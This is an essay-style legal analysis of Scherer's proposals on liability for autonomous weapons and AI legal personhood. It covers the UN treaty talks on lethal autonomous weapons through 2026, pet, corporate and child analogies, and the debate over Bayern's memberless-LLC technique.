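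Scherer preferred to require continuous human monitoring, with adequate means of control, whenever an army uses an autonomous weapon in combat. If the weapon did something illegal, the law would presume that the commander responsible for supervising it had been negligent, and command responsibility would follow. This would ensure that at least one person always had a strong reason to monitor the weapon.

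The surviving text of Scherer's post doesn't explain how that commander could rebut the presumption, because the relevant sentence breaks off after "if the human being shows". If proof of ordinary care were enough, the rule would mainly shift the burden of proof. A much harder test would bring the rule close to the strict liability he had just rejected.

Either version would face legal obstacles in a criminal court. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for example, protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof. The presumption may also fall on the wrong person. In Sana'a it would probably fall on the Lieutenant, while the general who sent fifty learning machines into several cities would face no presumption. Bo describes a similar pattern in some aviation cases, where automated systems had taken over more of the flying but the pilots still got the blame.

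Scherer's definition of a fully autonomous weapon excludes any weapon under continuous monitoring and control, so his rule amounts to a ban on fully autonomous weapons in combat. The rule would also remove much of these weapons' appeal. He had pointed out that armies might want weapons that need less supervision partly because flying drones is stressful, labour-intensive work for which the Air Force struggled to keep pilots.

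### The treaty talks

In March 2016 Scherer saw no sign that the convention's members were formally considering a protocol on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has since spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), included the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft would have required states to operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and to train the people in it to understand what the weapons can and cannot do.

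Under the draft, states were also to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This rule might not have prevented the deaths in Sana'a, because the mission stayed the same while the features the machine associated with a sniper nest changed. Another clause called for a legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. That review would help if learning counts as a modification, which is much the same question that Scherer left open in his scheme for certifying civilian AI.

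The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026. Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The report lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This was a loss for accountability, since officers can hardly acquire unit familiarity with a machine whose behaviour nobody can trace or explain.

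By then 76 states, 70 of them members of the convention, supported negotiating binding rules. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. At the review conference in Geneva that November, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night from the viewpoint of treaty supporters. At around two in the morning on 21 November, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

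The experts will report back in 2028. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the final decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so whatever the experts produce could be optional.

Scherer's rule of continuous monitoring is unlikely to be adopted in these talks. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey stated for the record, in another United Nations transcript, that the experts' references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Either country could veto a rule requiring such control.

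## Whether an AI system could be a legal person

Scherer's remedies for weapons and for civilian AI both depend on holding a human or a company responsible for the machine. In his posts on legal personhood, he considered holding the machine itself responsible. In 2016 he was open to changing the law to make an AI system a legal person. In 2017 he rejected Bayern's claim that American company law already allowed this.

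### Wolves, Chihuahuas and other comparisons

Scherer introduced his five comparisons in June 2016. Each gives the dinner guest with the broken wrist a different route to compensation.

If the robot were like a corporation, it could own property, and she would sue the robot. The family that owns it would pay only in the unusual cases where shareholders lose their protection, such as when they knowingly put in too little money to cover the company's debts.

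The common law has two rules for pets. If a farmer's pet wolf escapes and kills a neighbor's chickens, the farmer has to pay for them even if the wolf had always been tame, because the law classes wolves as dangerous by nature. If the pet is a Chihuahua, the neighbor may get nothing unless he can show that the farmer knew it was violent. Scherer suggested applying the wolf rule to risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, and the Chihuahua rule to systems that seem harmless or have a good safety record. The Chihuahua rule would presumably cover a dish-carrying robot, so the family would owe the guest money only if they had seen the robot bump into people before.

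This is close to the scheme in his Harvard article, which applies strict liability to uncertified systems and negligence to certified ones, except that a judge would classify the system after an accident. But a wolf has no manufacturer, so the comparison doesn't help decide what the robot's maker owes.

Under the employee comparison, the family would have to take care in choosing and supervising the robot, as employers do with staff. Scherer left out vicarious liability, the rule that matters most to victims, under which an employer pays for harm caused by an employee's carelessness however good the supervision was. Lior (2020) builds on that rule in *AI Entities as AI Agents*. Lior argues that because an AI system has no money, the person it acts for should pay, even if that person was not careless. Lior adds that the comparisons with products, animals and electronic persons all reduce to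 this one, since each ends with a human paying for harm done by a machine that cannot pay. The hard part is deciding whether the robot acts for the family, the manufacturer or both.

If the robot were like a child, its owner would be liable for harm it did in the owner's care, and it would gain rights as it "matured". That liability may be harsher than the law on real children, since American parents generally do not have to pay for a child's accident just because they are the parents. If the robot were like a prisoner, it would start with full civil rights and lose them by breaking the law. Society could then supervise it more closely, restrict it or delete it, though none of these punishments would pay the guest's hospital bill. Scherer noted that this would be difficult to do with a system spread across several jurisdictions.

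Scherer did not choose among the five comparisons in 2016. He returned to the subject in his Nevada article, but its title and subject headings do not show which comparison he came to prefer.

### The corporate model

Scherer gave most attention to corporations. He explained that in the Middle Ages a company generally had no legal existence apart from its owners, who could lose everything they had if it failed. People therefore invested only in companies they could closely control, so companies stayed small. Colonial trade and the Industrial Revolution needed more money than a few owners could raise. The modern corporation solved this problem by combining legal personhood with limited liability. Scherer thought the same combination might one day encourage investment in learning systems, whose makers might otherwise restrict them for fear of strict liability.

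The parallel with corporations is weaker than it looks. The robot manufacturer is probably a corporation already, so its investors have limited liability. Making the robot a legal person and limiting the manufacturer's liability for it would protect the manufacturer itself, which decides how the robot learns. Shareholders in a large company usually have little control over what it does, which is one reason limiting their liability seems fair.

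In July 2016, Scherer suggested that lawmakers could decide on an AI system's rights one at a time, beginning with the capacity to sue and be sued. If investment was the goal, he thought the system should probably also own property, which would give victims "an obvious source of funds". Someone would have to supply those funds, and Scherer did not say how much an AI person would have to hold. If the robot has $15,000 in its account and the guest's losses are $90,000, she is $75,000 short. Lawmakers could require the robot to carry insurance, but they could also require the family or the manufacturer to insure it without making it a person.

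The European Parliament proposed something similar in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, objected that makers would have less reason to prevent harm once liability passed to the robot, and the same objection applies to Scherer's version.

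He was less sure about other rights. The US Supreme Court had protected corporate political spending in *Citizens United*, a decision Scherer called "horrible", and had also given some religious protection to corporations with few owners. He asked whether a pharmaceutical AI might then refuse to dispense contraceptives, and whether its designer or its user would choose its religion. These examples cast doubt on his idea of granting rights one by one. Corporations first got rights for business reasons and later acquired political and religious ones, largely from judges. If a legislature gave AI systems only property rights, courts might still add others.

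Scherer worried mainly about control. A corporation can act only through people, so the public can tell itself that "humans are pulling the levers", but an autonomous AI system can act without them. Scherer thought this might justify stricter limits on AI persons than on corporate ones, but it also makes AI systems seem more human, which might justify giving them more rights. He did not decide between the two.

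A decade later Shruti Rajagopalan developed the case for caution in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons have operated through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". These legal persons include corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf, an Islamic endowment. This seems a stronger objection than the one about money, since insurance can cover a damages award but a judge cannot jail a robot for ignoring a court order. Lawmakers could require every AI person to have a human officer, but the result would resemble an ordinary company that uses software.

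### Bayern's company with no owners

Bayern came to the subject through digital money. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he pointed out that Bitcoin lets a program, such as one that manages a network of vending machines, control wealth without a bank account in anyone's name. He suggested that an LLC with no members (the LLC term for owners) could give such software a legal form. Bayern sets out the technique in four steps:

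1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program's hardware, and any intellectual property rights in it, to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can then own a house, sign contracts and go to court, while the program makes the company's decisions. Strictly speaking, only the company is a legal person.

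The dispute is about whether an LLC can continue to exist after its last member leaves. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period set in the operating agreement. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) argues that these are only default rules, so the founder can extend or remove the limit before leaving.

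Some critics of the idea thought it would work. In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki credited Bayern with demonstrating that anyone could give an algorithm legal personhood, but feared that human survival might be at stake.

### Scherer's objections

Scherer thought courts would reject the use of an LLC without members to make an AI system a legal person. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so he thought a company without members "ceases to be an LLC". He argued that in states that follow the uniform act, members or managers must run the company. He also noticed that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", and took this as a sign that the legislature had humans in mind.

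Bayern answers that a definition does not override the rules that follow it. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same statute says when a company can survive without members. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, even one with no members. The pronoun argument is the weakest of the three, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. In a 2017 post, Scherer wrote that the context "strongly indicates" that managers must be natural persons, but by the later Nevada article he had retreated to calling the pronouns only a "legislative Freudian slip".

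Bayern also has the better reading of the time limits in the uniform act. The act lists the dissolution rules that members cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not on the list. Scherer had argued that an operating agreement could not change when a company must dissolve because the act did not expressly allow it. He also relied on a 1934 New York decision that dissolution meant a corporation's "utter extinction", but the state's highest court reversed that decision a year later. Under modern statutes, a dissolved company survives while someone winds it up, which can take years, and it can still sue. This point helps Bayern less than he suggests, though, because a company being wound up is supposed to settle its affairs, not run a business indefinitely.

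Scherer's best argument is about what the legislatures intended. Bayern shows that Virginia and the uniform act let people form an LLC before it has any members, but the usual purpose is to keep a company "on the shelf" until someone wants to use it. Bayern concedes that a shelf company is different from one that software runs, and in a footnote he describes the New York and uniform-act periods as time limits for appointing a new member. These rules allow for a gap between owners, but nothing in them suggests that legislators meant a company to go without owners forever. A judge would probably side with Bayern on the text alone, but could reasonably side with Scherer after considering its purpose.

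In *Hellerstein v. Desert Lifestyles* (2018), a federal judge deciding which state an LLC belonged to remarked that California's version of the uniform act had no procedure for creating a memberless LLC. California Corporate & Securities Law's *The Memberless LLC And Diversity* finds some support for this in the statute, which refers to companies with one member, or more than one, "upon formation". This helps Scherer a little, but the case did not involve software, and the judge accepted that an LLC might lose its members later, which is what happens in Bayern's technique.

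### The robot's house

Scherer claimed more broadly that courts would reject Bayern's result as absurd. Bayern asks how the issue would ever reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the owner, and either they or the seller sues. The seller can hardly expect to get the house back and keep the money, and the neighbours have suffered no obvious legal wrong.

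He is right that a court would have little reason to undo the sale. But the court could let the sale stand and still order someone to wind up the company, sell the house for $390,000 and pay the creditors. Eight months is longer than either default period, so the company survives only if it validly changed the limit.

Bayern also chose plaintiffs without much of a grievance. Suppose instead that the robot injures a visitor, causing her $600,000 in losses. If the house is the company's only asset and has no mortgage, she recovers $390,000 and is $210,000 short. She would have good reason to argue that the company stopped being an LLC when its last member left and that the founder should pay the rest. She might not win that argument, though it would not be absurd. Bayern says a court would lack a practical motive to decide the question, but the visitor's claim would provide one.

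A careful founder could avoid the argument. In Bayern's cross-ownership version, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both. Each then has exactly one member, so neither the definition nor the time limit is a problem. Corporate law typically stops companies from voting shares in themselves that they hold through each other, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule. In another version, the founder appoints 1,000 strangers as members and requires 990 of them to agree to any change. Twenty of them accept a small payment to always vote no, so at most 980 can ever agree.

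Scherer seems to have accepted that something like this could work. In his first 2017 post he saw no provisions that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup", and in the Nevada article he agreed that software could effectively control an LLC, which would give it the functional equivalent of personhood. That leaves a narrow disagreement about whether a company can lose its last owner. The injured visitor might be no better off financially if a human had remained a member, because limited liability would protect that person too. But she would have someone to question in court, and that person might be able to switch the robot off.

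### State laws since then

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, animals, and natural features such as rivers. Similar bills were moving through other state legislatures in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an American think tank, warns that personhood could shield AI companies from liability for the harm their systems cause. That is a fair criticism of what Scherer tentatively suggested in 2016, which included limited liability for designers and manufacturers, but it is a weaker objection to a law that lets victims sue both the AI system and everyone behind it.

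*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article published online by the *California Law Review*, discusses the reasoning behind the Idaho and Utah laws and argues for keeping the question of AI personhood open. According to the article, today's AI does not qualify, but a later system might if it developed interests that matter morally or if making it a person would benefit society.

Laws of this kind may not stop Bayern's technique, because it does not require a state to recognize the AI as a person. The LLC is already a legal person, and it owns or uses the AI. A legislature that wanted to prevent the technique would do better to amend its LLC statute to require that a human always own or control the company, directly or through other entities. Even then, a founder could form the LLC in another state, since courts generally apply the law of the state of formation to a company's internal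 affairs.

Several states, by contrast, have changed their business laws to accommodate companies run entirely by computer code, Reyes reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021). Wyoming has a type of LLC for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that govern themselves partly through software. A law clinic has been designing one with an AI at its centre, according to Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025). The human members would tell the AI their values and objectives, and it would carry out a proposed action only after a majority approved. The clinic combines Wyoming's statute with a "legal fiction of AI personhood", so that the system can take part in business ventures and bear responsibility for them. But if people approve every action, humans still control the system, and it is not obvious what the fiction adds.
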